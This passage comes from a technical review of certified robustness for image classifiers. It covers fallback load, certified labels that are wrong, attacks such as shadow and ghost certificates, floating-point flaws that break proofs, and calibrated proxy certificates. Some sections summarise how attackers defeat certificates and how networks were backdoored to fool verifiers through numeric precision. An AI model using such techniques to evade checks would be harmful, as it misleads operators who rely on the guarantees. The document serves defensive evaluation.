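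How much an overload matters depends on the fallback. Lorenz and colleagues describe a self-driving car that must ask its driver to take over at every sign with a certain sticker, and an app store whose human reviewers have to examine so many programs that updates stop. A safe stop creates no queue, but it would let anyone with a sticker bring a car to a halt. They advise building a fallback that can handle the system's full load, even if tests on clean data suggest it will only receive an occasional difficult case.

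### Limits on what an attacker can force

Planning for the full load may be too expensive, since it requires enough reviewers to do all the work without the model. Lorenz and colleagues therefore ask for guarantees on how often an attacker can make a system abstain. Some certified defences already let users calculate such a limit, although their designers mostly present the figures as measures of robustness.

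An attacker limited to small perturbations cannot force abstention on images certified to twice the attack limit. The operator can count these images in a test set. Suppose a smoothed classifier answers only if the certified radius is at least 0.5, and attackers can move an image by up to 0.5. In the ImageNet test by Horváth and colleagues, the smoothed network alone was correct with a radius of 1.0 on 42.2% of images. Apart from sampling error, an attacker could therefore force at most 57.8% of images into the fallback.

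The table applies the same reasoning to the defences against patches and to ACES.

| Defence and images | Attack | What triggers the fallback | Largest share an attacker can send there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, ImageNet | Distance of 0.5 | Radius below 0.5 | 57.8% |
| ACES at θ = 0.1, ImageNet | Distance of 1.0 | Selection of the core network | 68.2% |
| CrossCert, ImageNet | 2% patch | A warning | 60.5% |
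| MRCert, ImageNet | 32-pixel patch | No certificate | 84.4% |
| MRCert, ImageNette | 16-pixel patch | No certificate | 12.6% |

These shares include images that go to the fallback without any attack. The ACES selector already sends 55.0% of clean images there, so an attacker can add at most 13.2 percentage points. With MRCert on ImageNet, the limit is so high that an operator might as well plan for the fallback to handle every image. On the easier ImageNette images with a small patch, a team that can review one image in eight would be enough.

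The limits assume that the attacker alters images that resemble the test set. An attacker who can submit their own images, as on a photo-sharing site, can choose ones that the system never certifies. In that case, only a cap on submissions or a fallback that can handle every image limits the load.

These limits still hold for a backdoored network if the operator computes them on the network in use, because the proofs apply to that network regardless of its training. But the limits cover the attacker's mark only if it belongs to the assumed perturbation set. The mark in Lorenz and colleagues' experiments changed a few pixels by far more than their certificates allowed. A limit for patches, unlike one for small perturbations, could cover such a mark.

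## Certified answers that are wrong

A fallback procedure receives only the images that a system cannot certify. When the system certifies an image, it returns the label directly, and that label can still be wrong.

### When the classifier misread the original

Some certified labels are wrong even without an attack, and the share depends on how difficult the task is. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, studied networks that, like GloRo Nets, get their certificates from Lipschitz constants. On CIFAR-10, about 46% of test images passed the check for a distance of 0.141, but only 36% both passed and were labeled correctly, so more than a fifth of the certified labels were wrong. On MNIST, with a distance of 0.3, roughly one in a thousand certified labels was wrong.

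In *Position*, Cullen and colleagues describe an extreme case of certified errors, in which a smoothed classifier gives every image the same label with 75% of the votes. With σ = 0.5, every image would have a certified radius of about 0.34. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so nine in ten of its images would be certified with the wrong label.

### When the change exceeds the bound

The symmetry argument links the label of a received image to that of the original, but it works only if the original lies within the received image's certified radius. If an attacker moves an image by 3 and the altered image has a certified radius of 1, the certificate is true but does not apply to the original.

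Such a change can be hard to see, because tiny changes to many pixels add up. Brightening every pixel of a standard ImageNet image by one step out of 255 moves the image by a Euclidean distance of about 1.5. This change would rarely fool a classifier, but it shows that an attacker can exceed the bound with changes that are hard to see. Slight rotations can also move an image far by this measure.

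Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, searched for smooth changes in light and shade that make a smoothed classifier give the same wrong label to noisy copies of an image. They succeeded on every image where the classifier did not abstain, and on 98.5% when they allowed only changes that preserved the colour balance. The table compares the certified radii of unaltered and attacked images.

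| Images | Noise σ | Average radius, unaltered | Average radius, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that the attacked images had larger radii on average, but on ImageNet this is true only for the lightest noise. They tried only ten of the 999 wrong labels on ImageNet to save computing time, so a fuller search might have found larger radii.

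They also attacked CIFAR-10 networks trained with CROWN-IBP, which certifies images by calculating the range of values each unit can take. For changes of up to 2 brightness steps per pixel, the larger networks gave a certified wrong label to an average of 50% of the attacked images and a certified right label to 46% of the unaltered ones. (The paper's text gives the attack's success rate as roughly 15%, which does not match its table.) With a limit of 8 steps, the shares were 33% and 29%.

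In *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, Vo, Haq and colleagues (2026) asked whether an attacker needs such large changes. They altered only the regions that mattered most to the classifier and limited the distance to between 2 and 10, while the older method needed about 13 in their examples. They tested a single smoothed network, an ensemble of three, and DensePure, which uses a diffusion model to remove the noise before a transformer classifies the image. For each defence and noise level, they chose 100 ImageNet images that the defence had correctly labelled and certified.

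At σ = 0.25, the new attack made the ensemble mislabel almost every image, compared with about 40% for the older attack. A stricter test counted an attack as successful only if the image received a certificate for a label chosen in advance. The new attack succeeded on over 80% of images, and the older one on just over 20%. DensePure resisted the new attack best, but at σ = 0.25 it still mislabeled 30% to 100% of images, depending on the distance allowed.

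In one example, a photograph's certified radius rose from 0.40 to 1.23 after an attack of size 4. The new certificate looked three times as strong, but its radius covered less than a third of the distance back to the original image.

Vo and colleagues also showed pairs of attacked images to people recruited online, who judged the new attack's version more natural in 58% to 74% of comparisons. Both images in each pair had been altered, so the result does not measure how many people would notice that something was wrong.

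### How far the attacker has to go

Certificates still make these attacks harder. Two certified neighbourhoods with different labels cannot overlap, since any image in both would need two labels. If the original image has a certified radius of R, and the system answers only when the received image has a radius of at least r, an attacker has to move the image by at least R + r to get a different certified label. In the example above, that minimum was 1.63, which is only slightly more than the distance covered by brightening the whole image by one step.

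Both attack studies tested only defences against small perturbations, but patches can also make a defence certify a wrong answer. In the earlier voting example, "dog" led "cat" by 140 votes to 60. One 32-pixel patch could change 50 votes, which let "cat" win, but too narrowly for a certificate. Two such patches, far enough apart, could change 100 votes. "Cat" would then win by 160 to 40, and the defence would certify it.

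MRCert, the masking defence that can certify attacked images, resists this better on some images. It certifies a label only if the network gives that label under every choice of three masks, in some cases with a fourth mask held in place. If an attacker adds up to three patches of the assumed size, one of those choices covers them all, leaving only the original image with masks on it. If the original is round-trip certified, the network gives the original label under any four masks, so MRCert cannot certify any other label. To get a wrong label certified, an attacker would need a fourth patch, or one too large for three masks to cover. On ImageNet with 32-pixel patches, this protects the 15.6% of images that are correctly labelled and round-trip certified.

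### When the bound is too generous

A larger bound is not always safer, because a large enough change can alter what the picture shows. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed this on MNIST in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They took a network that was correct and certified on 87% of test digits for changes of up to 40% of the brightness range per pixel. Within that limit, they altered digits so that people would read them differently. The network's labels matched people's on 60% of the digits produced by an automated search and on 12% of those altered by hand. As its certificates guaranteed, the network kept the old label on pictures that now showed a different digit.

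MNIST is unusual because its certified bounds are large compared with the differences between digits. On ImageNet, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changed the image by a Euclidean distance of 19, far more than the radii in the tests above. Changes outside the bound are therefore the pressing problem for photographs, but Tramèr and colleagues expect changes inside the bound that alter the correct label to become a problem as certified radii grow.

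### When certificates guide the attack

A certificate can also help an attacker search. The attacker can skip the certified region around a correctly labelled image, because the label doesn't change there. Once the attacker has found an image with a wrong label, its certificate shows how far they can move back towards the original without losing that label. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack that uses both facts to look for the smallest change that gives a wrong label with a certified radius above zero.

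The table compares it with projected gradient descent, a standard attack, on smoothed networks with σ = 0.5. The median covers successful attacks only.

| Images | Success, guided | Median change, guided | Success, standard | Median change, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 2.02 | 91% | 2.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | 91% | 0.83 | 92% | 0.92 |
| ImageNet | 63% | 1.14 | 82% | 2.05 |

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the guided attack needed 7% to 10% smaller changes and had almost the same success rate. The gap on ImageNet is less informative because the guided attack failed on many more images, which may have been the ones that need large changes.

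*Et Tu Certifications* recommends keeping certificates confidential. To do this, the system should release only the label, because anyone who knows the vote shares and the noise level can calculate the radius. But users then can't tell which labels have a guarantee. If the system abstains when certification fails, every response also reveals whether certification succeeded. Secrecy also doesn't stop an attacker who has a copy of the network and can run the certifier, as most certified defences assume the attacker can. Secrecy therefore makes more sense for a public service with a private network than for a product that people can take apart.

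### Proofs that fail on the running program

The certificate was true in every case so far, but it can also be false, because most proofs treat a network's numbers as exact, while computers round them. In single precision, a common number format for neural networks, adding 1 to 2²⁴ and then subtracting 2²⁴ gives 0 instead of 1.

Randomized smoothing assumes that the noisy copies of two nearby images overlap, so that votes around one image carry information about the other. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) show that rounding can destroy this overlap, because the last digits of a noisy pixel value may reveal the original value. They built a classifier of single pixel values that looks for this trace. Smoothing certified a radius of 1.26 around one value, but the smoothed classifier gave a different label to a value 0.82 away. For a two-class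 version of CIFAR-10, they built a classifier that smoothing certified with a radius of 3 on all 1,000 images tested, even though each image had a differently labelled neighbour within a distance of 1.

These classifiers were built to fail, and on ordinary networks Voráček and Hein found almost no difference between the usual certificates and their corrected ones. They worry more about a company that designs a network to pass an official robustness test. Their repair rounds every noisy copy to whole brightness steps and draws the rounded noise directly from random integers, which avoids untracked rounding errors. If the operator reuses the same noise for all images, the time per ImageNet image rises only from 8.65 to 8.67 seconds.

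The repair still needs trustworthy random numbers. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) tampered with one bit in every 64 inside a random number generator. This could make smoothing's robustness estimates wrong by a factor of up to 81, and the randomness tests recommended by NIST, the US standards agency, did not detect the tampering.

Rounding can also inflate the radius that a certifier calculates. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, exploited this error to break certificates, with success rates of up to 23% for a linear classifier on MNIST and up to 15% for a neural network. They propose calculating with intervals that always contain the exact value.

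A certifier that makes no rounding errors can still issue false certificates if the network rounds. Murray tested one that uses exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of correctness. With three normally trained networks, the false certificates Murray found were for changes of about two millionths or less, and a search at the usual distances found none. Murray then altered the weights so that large internal values cancelled in exact arithmetic but left rounding errors when the network ran. Each network lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. At the usual distances, the search now found false certificates for 24 MNIST images, 204 Fashion MNIST images and 370 CIFAR-10 images (7.9% of the certified CIFAR-10 images). A better search might find more.

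Murray's repair calculates how much rounding could change the scores and requires the leading class to win by that much more. It certifies nothing on the altered networks. On the normal networks, the share of images both correctly classified and certified fell from 95.40% to 95.31% on MNIST, but from 35.95% to 27.52% on CIFAR-10. The check takes a few milliseconds per image.

The program the operator runs may also differ from the one the verifier checked. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks with backdoors triggered by the computer instead of the image. One labelled 98.11% of MNIST digits correctly with 64-bit numbers and 0.11% with 32-bit numbers. Another scored 98.11% when a graphics card processed ten images at a time and 0.11% when it processed them one at a time, because the order of the additions changed. All eight verification tools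 they tested caught the second backdoor but missed the first.

Szász and colleagues do not offer a complete solution. They expect that a sound verifier would have to match the exact precision and order of operations used in deployment, and that the deployed system would have to compute the same way every time. Until such tools exist, an operator can at least keep the hardware, software libraries and batch size constant, and repeat the certification after changing any of them. Murray's method assumes standard arithmetic, so it does not cover specialised hardware that uses non-standard arithmetic.

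Masking defences don't calculate a radius, but they assume that the network gives the same label to identical masked copies. This assumption could fail when two classes are nearly tied if the order of floating-point additions varies between runs.

For an operator who trained the network and controls the computer, rounding error is a much smaller risk than misclassified original images or changes beyond the bound. It matters more when the network comes from an outside supplier.

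### What certification promised

Apart from the numerical failures, none of these errors contradicts the theorems. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* argues that resistance to small changes is a minimum requirement for security-critical uses, and that certification is valuable because it ends the cycle of new attacks and defences. The researchers who obtained certificates for wrong labels agree that those certificates were valid. Ghiasi and colleagues and Vo and colleagues both present their results as a warning against treating a certificate as a sign that the label is correct.

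Whether users understand this depends on what the system shows them. CERTIFY, the smoothing procedure, returns a label and a radius, such as "panda, 0.75". The radius gives the bound, but as Cullen and colleagues point out in *Position*, it means little to someone who doesn't know how far apart images of different classes usually are. A GloRo Net returns only the label, so the user has to learn elsewhere that every label has a guarantee and for what distance. MRCert reports whether a label is certified. None of these outputs includes a reminder that the label may be wrong, or the share of certified labels that were wrong in tests.

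Researchers use "robust" in two ways. Murray calls an answer robust if it stays the same throughout the neighbourhood, while Voráček and Hein's definition of "certifiably robust" also requires the label to be correct. A reader who learned the second definition would wrongly take a certificate based on the first to mean that the label is correct.

Cullen and colleagues fear that certification may become "security theater". They reject the reply that only technical users will see these systems, because others will later rely on them. They did not test how users interpret certificates. In the study of clinicians described earlier, people misread a deferral even after confirming that they knew what it meant, which suggests that a single explanation may not be enough. An operator could state the certificate's limits next to each label, for example: "No change smaller than 0.5 affects this label.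 In tests, one in five such labels was wrong."

### What abstention leaves behind

If a system abstains whenever certification fails, every wrong label it returns is certified. Murray's CIFAR-10 network would withhold 54% of its answers under the exact-arithmetic check, and 22% of the answers it did return would be wrong even without an attack.

Abstention does stop attacks that fall short of their target label. When Vo and colleagues tried to force a particular label, the single smoothed network at σ = 0.5 abstained on 84% of the images with changes of size 2 and on 45% with changes of size 10.

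Requiring a larger radius does not reliably exclude wrong certified answers. In the CIFAR-10 test at σ = 0.12, the attacked images had radii tightly clustered around 0.22, while those of the unaltered images varied widely around 0.14. A rule that required a radius of at least 0.2 would have accepted nearly all the attacked images and rejected more than half of the unaltered ones. With heavier noise on ImageNet, the attacked images had smaller radii on average, so a threshold would have rejected more of them, but the two groups still overlapped. To find certified errors, an operator has to check a sample of certified labels, including some with large radii, against the true labels.

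## Measuring how often users are falsely reassured

A user who receives a certified label, or a label without a warning, wants to know how likely that label is to be wrong. Clean accuracy does not measure this, because it also counts labels that came with a warning or without a certificate. Certified accuracy does not measure it either, because it is calculated over all images rather than only those with certified labels.

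The choice of total can reverse a comparison. Zargarbashi and colleagues ran randomized smoothing on ImageNet with a ResNet and, separately, with a vision transformer whose inputs were first denoised by a diffusion model. The last column below is calculated from the two before it.

| Network and radius | Certified | Certified and right | Certified labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 0.25 | 64.91% | 53.61% | 17.4% |
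| Transformer, 0.25 | 78.96% | 55.23% | 30.1% |
| ResNet, 0.50 | 54.65% | 47.62% | 12.9% |
| Transformer, 0.50 | 68.44% | 51.60% | 24.6% |

A user who trusts the transformer's certificates gets a wrong label almost twice as often as one who trusts the ResNet's, even though the transformer has the higher certified accuracy at both radii and would rank first in a typical results table. Part of the difference may come from sampling, since the transformer labelled 10,000 noisy copies of each image and the ResNet 2,000. More copies make it easier to certify both right and wrong labels.

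### Four ratios for defences that warn

In the HiCert paper, Zhou and colleagues measure three ratios on unattacked images:

silent accuracy = (right labels without a warning) / (all labels without a warning)

false alert ratio = (right labels with a warning) / (all right labels)

false silent ratio = (wrong labels without a warning) / (all wrong labels)

The user's risk is one minus the silent accuracy, which is the share of labels without a warning that are wrong. The false silent ratio is instead the share of wrong labels that come without a warning. If a classifier mislabels 2 images out of 1,000 and gives no warnings, its false silent ratio is 100%, but a label without a warning is wrong only 0.2% of the time.

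The fourth ratio comes from tests with real attacks:

defence success ratio = (images for which every wrong label the attack produced came with a warning) / (all images attacked)

An image also counts as a success if the attack never produced a wrong label for it. The ratio therefore reflects both the network's resistance to the attack and the quality of the warnings.

### Eight cases

An image's label can be right or wrong, with or without a warning, and the image can be certified or not, which makes eight cases. The table gives the percentage of unattacked ImageNet images in each case, for 32-pixel patches and the same masked autoencoder throughout. PatchGuard++'s rule and HiCert both use a confidence threshold τ of 0.8.

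| Case | Label | Warning | Certified | PatchGuard++ | Agreement checking | HiCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Yes | Yes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 39.6 |
| 2 | Right | No | Yes | 42.4 | 69.3 | 42.4 |
| 3 | Right | Yes | No | 0.5 | 13.2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | Right | No | No | 39.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 5 | Wrong | Yes | Yes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.9 |
| 6 | Wrong | No | Yes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 7 | Wrong | Yes | No | 0.3 | 10.9 | 4.6 |
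| 8 | Wrong | No | No | 17.2 | 6.6 | 1.1 |

In cases 2, 4, 6 and 8, the user sees a label without a warning. Under agreement checking, these cases make up 75.9% of images, and 91.3% of their labels are right. Under HiCert, they make up only 43.5% of images, but 97.5% of their labels are right. The risk that a label shown without a warning is wrong therefore falls from 8.7% to 2.5%, but the false alert ratio rises from 16.0% to 48.6%.

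Case 4 for PatchGuard++ and case 1 for HiCert contain the same images, which the network labels correctly but with low confidence under at least one mask. PatchGuard++ returns their labels without a warning, and HiCert adds one.

Case 6 is empty because Zhou and colleagues use the wrong-label definition, under which a certified image with a wrong label always triggers a warning. Under the changed-label definition that PatchCensor and ViP use, the 6.6% of images that agreement checking puts in case 8 would move to case 6. Users would see the same wrong labels, still without a warning, but the images would count as certified.

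### What a lower risk costs

The next table shows how the threshold changes these ratios. All figures are percentages.

| Rule | Certified accuracy | Images without a warning | Silent accuracy | False alert ratio | False silent ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard++, τ = 0.9 | 13.7 | 99.8 | 82.6 | 0.2 | 99.7 |
| PatchGuard++, τ = 0.5 | 61.4 | 92.0 | 84.7 | 5.6 | 80.3 |
| Agreement checking | 69.3 | 75.9 | 91.3 | 16.0 | 37.9 |
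| HiCert, τ = 0.5 | 77.9 | 65.1 | 94.3 | 25.6 | 21.3 |
| HiCert, τ = 0.8 | 82.0 | 43.5 | 97.5 | 48.6 | 6.1 |
| HiCert, τ = 0.9 | 82.4 | 13.9 | 98.6 | 83.4 | 1.3 |

PatchGuard++ at τ = 0.9 hardly ever warns, so users learn almost nothing from the absence of a warning. Its silent accuracy is 82.6%, almost the same as the bare network's accuracy of 82.5%.

HiCert's last two rows have almost the same certified accuracy, but the stricter setting reduces the number of labels that reach the user without a warning by two thirds. Someone who chose τ by certified accuracy alone would pick 0.9 and get a system that warns on 86% of ordinary images.

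A better way to choose is to work out how many extra false alarms it takes to catch one more wrong label. Going from agreement checking to HiCert at τ = 0.5 catches 2.9 more wrong labels per 100 images and adds warnings to 7.9 right ones, or about three false alarms for each extra error caught. Raising τ from 0.5 to 0.8 adds about seven false alarms per extra error caught, and raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds about 32. These ratios cover only unattacked images. The same changes also improve protection under attack, so an operator who expects attacks can accept more false alarms per error caught.

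Reviewers also need to know how often a warned label is wrong. Under agreement checking, 45% of the warned labels on unattacked images are wrong. Under HiCert at τ = 0.8, 29% are, so a reviewer who assumed that a warned label was wrong would usually be mistaken.

The ratios also depend on which attack the operator prepares for, even if no attack occurs. For patches covering 1% of the image in total, HiCert's false alert ratio was 47.1% with masks for one square, 55.6% with masks for a rectangle of any shape and 61.2% with masks for two squares. Silent accuracy rose only slightly across the same three sets of masks, from 97.5% to 98.2% and 98.3%.

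### One name for several figures

Papers often define certified accuracy differently. Some count a clean image only if it triggers no warning, while the HiCert paper counts it either way. By the stricter count, HiCert at τ = 0.8 would keep only case 2, and its certified accuracy would fall from 82.0% to 42.4%, far below agreement checking's 69.3%. A reader needs both counts to know how many correctly labelled images the guarantee covers and how many of those it covers without a false alarm.

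PatchCensor's results needed correcting for this reason. Zhou and colleagues found that the main tables of the published paper put different metrics under the same names, so they took their figures from a corrected version. In that version, Huang and colleagues still list PatchCensor's clean accuracy of 81.8% in the same column as PatchGuard++'s 62.96%, although only the second figure takes warnings into account. They mention in a footnote that their definition differs from the one in earlier work. Under PatchGuard++'s definition, PatchCensor's clean accuracy would be 69.4%, and its lead would shrink from about 19 percentage points to about 6.

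The corrected version has other inconsistencies. Its abstract still gives a certified accuracy of 67.1% on ImageNet, while its main table gives 69.4%, the result after fine-tuning. The figures for traffic signs differ between the main table and a more detailed one, and Zhou and colleagues chose those in the detailed table.

Huang and colleagues also report the accuracy among "verified" inputs. PatchCensor verifies an input exactly when it does not warn about it, so on unattacked images this accuracy is the same as silent accuracy.

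Clean accuracy has a different meaning for recovery defences such as PatchCleanser. It is the accuracy of the labels that the whole defence returns, so Xiang and colleagues get slightly different values with different mask sets, whereas PatchCensor's clean accuracy is that of the network alone. Zhou and colleagues calculate adversarial certified accuracy, such as MRCert's 35.1% on ImageNet, only over the attacked images that the network mislabelled.

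### Tests with real attacks

The ratios on unattacked images do not measure how a defence behaves under attack, as Zhou and colleagues caution. They therefore attacked 500 images from each of ImageNet, CIFAR-100 and the German traffic signs, with patches 32, 64 and 96 pixels wide. The attack followed the network's gradients for 150 steps from each of 80 random starts per image. They checked the image after every step and counted the defence as having failed on that image if it ever had a wrong label and no warning.

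This test is demanding because the attack gets up to 12,000 chances per image. But it is also lenient, because the attack used full information about the network and none about the defence, so it was not aimed at removing warnings.

Agreement checking still failed on more than a quarter of ImageNet images at every patch size. In one comparison, its defence success ratio was 67.2%, against 94% for HiCert at τ = 0.8. PatchGuard++'s rule scored between 6.4% and 49.4%, depending on the settings. HiCert stayed above 80% in all the tests the researchers summarise. With 500 images, the margin of error on 94% is about two percentage points, which is small compared with these gaps.

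Agreement checking failed on only 6.8% to 18.8% of traffic signs, although at 32 pixels it cannot certify about a quarter of them. The attack succeeded on almost every uncertified ImageNet image, but with the smallest patch it succeeded on only slightly more than a quarter of uncertified traffic signs. The other uncertified signs may be safe but hard to certify, or an attack that targeted the warnings might succeed on them too.

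The share of images on which a defence would withstand every allowed attack is therefore at least the certified ratio and at most the defence success ratio. The certified ratio is the share of all images that are certified, whether or not the label is right. The defence success ratio is an upper limit because a stronger attack can only reduce it. For HiCert at τ = 0.8 and 32-pixel patches on ImageNet, the certified ratio is 93.8%, so at most 6.2% of images are open to attack.

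### How the share of attacks changes the risk

The risk behind a label without a warning also depends on how many of the incoming images someone has attacked. Let a be that share. On unattacked images, let n be the share without a warning and s the share with a wrong label and no warning. Let t be the share of attacked images that end up with a wrong label and no warning. If all other attacked images trigger warnings, which is the worst case for the user, then

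risk = [(1 − a)·s + a·t] / [(1 − a)·n + a·t].

For agreement checking on ImageNet, n is 75.9% and s is 6.6%. If attackers choose images at random and succeed on every uncertified one, t is 30.7%. For HiCert at τ = 0.8, n is 43.5%, s is 1.1% and, under the same assumptions, t is 6.2%.

Attackers may instead pick only images that the defence cannot certify. If every such attack succeeds, t is 100%. The table gives the risk in both situations.

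| Share of images attacked | Agreement checking, random images | HiCert, random images | Agreement checking, chosen images | HiCert, chosen images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.7% | 2.5% | 8.7% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 9.1% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 4.7% |
| 10% | 12.6% | 4.0% | 20.4% | 22.4% |
| 50% | 35.0% | 14.7% | 60.6% | 70.5% |

When attacks are rare, almost all wrong labels given without a warning are the network's mistakes on unattacked images. An operator could then reduce the risk more by using a more accurate network than by strengthening the defence, unless the few attacked images matter far more than the rest.

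When attackers choose their images, HiCert's risk overtakes that of agreement checking at an attack share below 10%. HiCert lets through fewer labels for unattacked images, so successful attacks make up a larger share of all the labels it accepts. Suitable images are harder to find with HiCert, though, because it leaves only 6.2% of ImageNet uncertified, and an attacker who wants to alter a particular stop sign cannot switch to another.

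Warnings are also weak evidence of an attack when attacks are rare. If attackers alter a random 1% of images, at most about 3% of warnings from agreement checking and at most about 2% of warnings from HiCert come from attacked images. A reviewer could check dozens of warnings without seeing an attack, and might well start to dismiss the warnings.

### Estimating a certificate with one run of the network

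Some users get no certificate because the system has no time to compute one. Two methods from 2026 replace the thousands of noisy copies used in randomized smoothing with an estimate that takes little compute, and use a separate set of images to limit how often the estimate is wrong.

In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) train a second network, called a surrogate, to predict how the original network would classify noisy copies of an image. They record these classifications, or votes, once for every training image, using up to 10,000 copies of each, and train the surrogate to predict the vote shares from the image without noise. The surrogate starts as a copy of the original network, and they train only its final part.

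The surrogate can overestimate the leading class's share, so the next step is calibration:

1. Take M images that played no part in training.
2. For each, compute the surrogate's top share q and a cautious lower bound p on that class's true share, using real noisy copies.
3. Sort the differences q − p, and choose as the correction δ a value that all but a fraction γ of them stay below.
4. For a new image, subtract δ from q and compute the radius σΦ⁻¹(q − δ).

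Suppose σ = 0.25, δ = 0.05, and the surrogate predicts a share of q = 0.90 for "panda". The corrected share, q − δ, is 0.85, and the radius is 0.26. If the corrected share is one half or less, the image gets no certificate.

For a new image from the same source as the calibration images, the corrected share is no greater than the true share with probability at least 1 − β − γ, where β allows for sampling error during calibration. If the corrected share is no greater than the true share and the radius is positive, the surrogate and the smoothed classifier give the image the same label, and the smoothed classifier keeps that label within the radius.

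On four sets of images, the share correctly labelled with a positive radius was within 0.84 percentage points of the share under ordinary smoothing with 10,000 copies. On CIFAR-10, for example, it was 70.26%, compared with 70.88% for ordinary smoothing. Each new image needs one run of the surrogate, but recording votes and training take a lot of computation. Park and colleagues therefore estimate that the method saves computation only after 50,000 to 100,000 images, or about 200,000 if the alternative is smoothing that stops sampling early.

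Park and colleagues' main results allow a failure rate of 25%, compared with the 0.1% that Cohen and colleagues used for smoothing. Park and colleagues allowed ordinary smoothing the same 25% rate to make the comparison fair, and also tested their own method with limits down to 1%. But a reader who sees only that the two methods have similar certified accuracy would not know how weak both guarantees are.

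A comparison with an older surrogate also shows the limits of certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the older surrogate's certified accuracy was 72.79%, higher than RRISE's. But with the older surrogate, two thirds of all test images had a corrected share between 0.5 and 0.75, and so radii below 0.17, compared with only 16% for RRISE.

### A limit on false approvals

Zargarbashi and colleagues' proxy certificates offer a different guarantee. A proxy is a test that approves or rejects a label in place of the full certificate and uses less compute. Their proxy adds noise to the image once and approves the label if the network's score for that label exceeds a threshold λ. A false approval occurs when the proxy approves a label that an attack has changed.

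To set λ, they take 200 to 500 unlabelled clean images and run the full certificate on each. Only images that fail can lead to a false approval, because no allowed attack can change the label of an image that passes. λ therefore has to be high enough that the proxy approves very few of the images that fail.

An attacker can also move an image to make approval more likely, and the smoothing theorem limits by how much. To keep false approvals below α for attacks of size r, the calibrated rate has to stay below

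Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ).

With α = 5%, σ = 0.5 and r = 0.14, this is 2.7%. The method adds one to the count of approvals as a safety margin, so with 500 calibration images the proxy may approve at most 12 that lack a certificate. For r = 0.5, it may approve only one such image. For r = 0.75, the margin alone exceeds the limit, so no threshold that approves anything is acceptable.

The table shows the results for the ResNet on ImageNet at a radius of 0.14. A fallback system runs the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects an image.

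| Method | Approved | Approved and right | Runs of the network per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full certificate | 70.06% | 56.08% | 2,000 |
| Proxy alone | 56.11% | 48.53% | 51 |
| Proxy, then full certificate | 72.35% | not given here | 829 |

The method uses 50 of the 51 runs to choose the label and one to decide on approval. A version that takes the label and the approval decision from the same noisy copy needs only one run, but its guarantee covers a label that can change from one run to the next.

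The fallback system approves 2.29 percentage points more images than the full certificate does. The full certificate would have rejected these extra images, which make up about 4% of the proxy's approvals. An attack could change the labels of some of them, but not necessarily all.

A label can be wrong even when the limit on false approvals is met. The proxy has a weaker guarantee than the full certificate, but about 14% of the labels it approved were wrong with no attack, compared with 20% for the full certificate. The proxy probably does better here because it selects images on which the network is confident.

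Larger radii are harder. At a radius of 0.5, the proxy approved 29.01% of images, while the full certificate approved 54.65%. Using more computation for calibration helps. For the transformer at that radius, increasing the number of noisy copies per calibration image from 1,000 to 20,000 raised the approved share from 39.2% to 49.8%.

### What an average guarantee promises

Both methods limit a rate over many images, but not the rate among the images that the user is told to trust. If a system with a 25% failure limit certifies 40% of images, all the failures could be among those, leaving up to 62.5% of the certificates unsupported. With the proxy, a 5% limit on all images allows false approvals to make up 8.9% of approved images at a radius of 0.14 and 17.2% at a radius of 0.5.

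The limits also hold only on average over possible calibration sets, so the rate with an unlucky set can exceed them. With the transformer at a radius of zero, Zargarbashi and colleagues measured a rate of 5.79% against a limit of 5%. A system that meets the limit overall can also far exceed it for a rare class.

The two guarantees differ most when someone alters the images. The proxy's limit holds even if an attacker changes every image as harmfully as possible within the allowed distance, as long as the attacker cannot predict the noise. When Zargarbashi and colleagues ran an attack designed to break smoothing, false approvals stayed below the limit.

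RRISE's calibration covers only images from the same source as the calibration set, and an attacked image is not from that source. An attacker could look for an altered image on which the surrogate greatly overestimates the vote. The certificate for the clean original does not prevent this. It guarantees that the smoothed classifier would give the altered image the same label, but the deployed system uses the surrogate, which may give a different label. Park and colleagues recommend monitoring incoming images and recalibrating when they change, which would help more with new cameras or seasons than with a deliberate attack.

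Neither average limits the success rate of an attacker who chooses the original images. Suppose a proxy always fails on one breed of dog that makes up 5% of the images, and never fails otherwise. It meets a 5% limit, but an attacker who submits only that breed succeeds every time. Zargarbashi and colleagues exclude this attacker by assuming that the clean images follow the usual distribution. They suggest uses where a low error rate does little harm, such as auditing large datasets or deciding when to run the computationally intensive certificate.

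Repeated attempts are another problem, because the proxy draws new noise each time. If it approves a harmful image 20% of the time, someone who submits that image ten times has an 89% chance of at least one approval. An operator can limit the number of attempts or keep the first decision for each image, although an attacker may get around the second rule by submitting slightly different copies.

An ordinary certificate holds regardless of who chose the image, apart from the small sampling error in smoothing. But the error rate among certified labels and silent accuracy both depend on who chose the images, because an attacker can choose to submit only images that the network already misclassifies.

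### What an evaluation should report

Which figures matter depends on what the system does with inputs it cannot certify. If the system issues certificates or approvals as inputs arrive, the relevant figures also depend on what it tells users about the inputs that pass.

| What the system does | Figures for unattacked images | Figures for attacked images |
|---|---|---|
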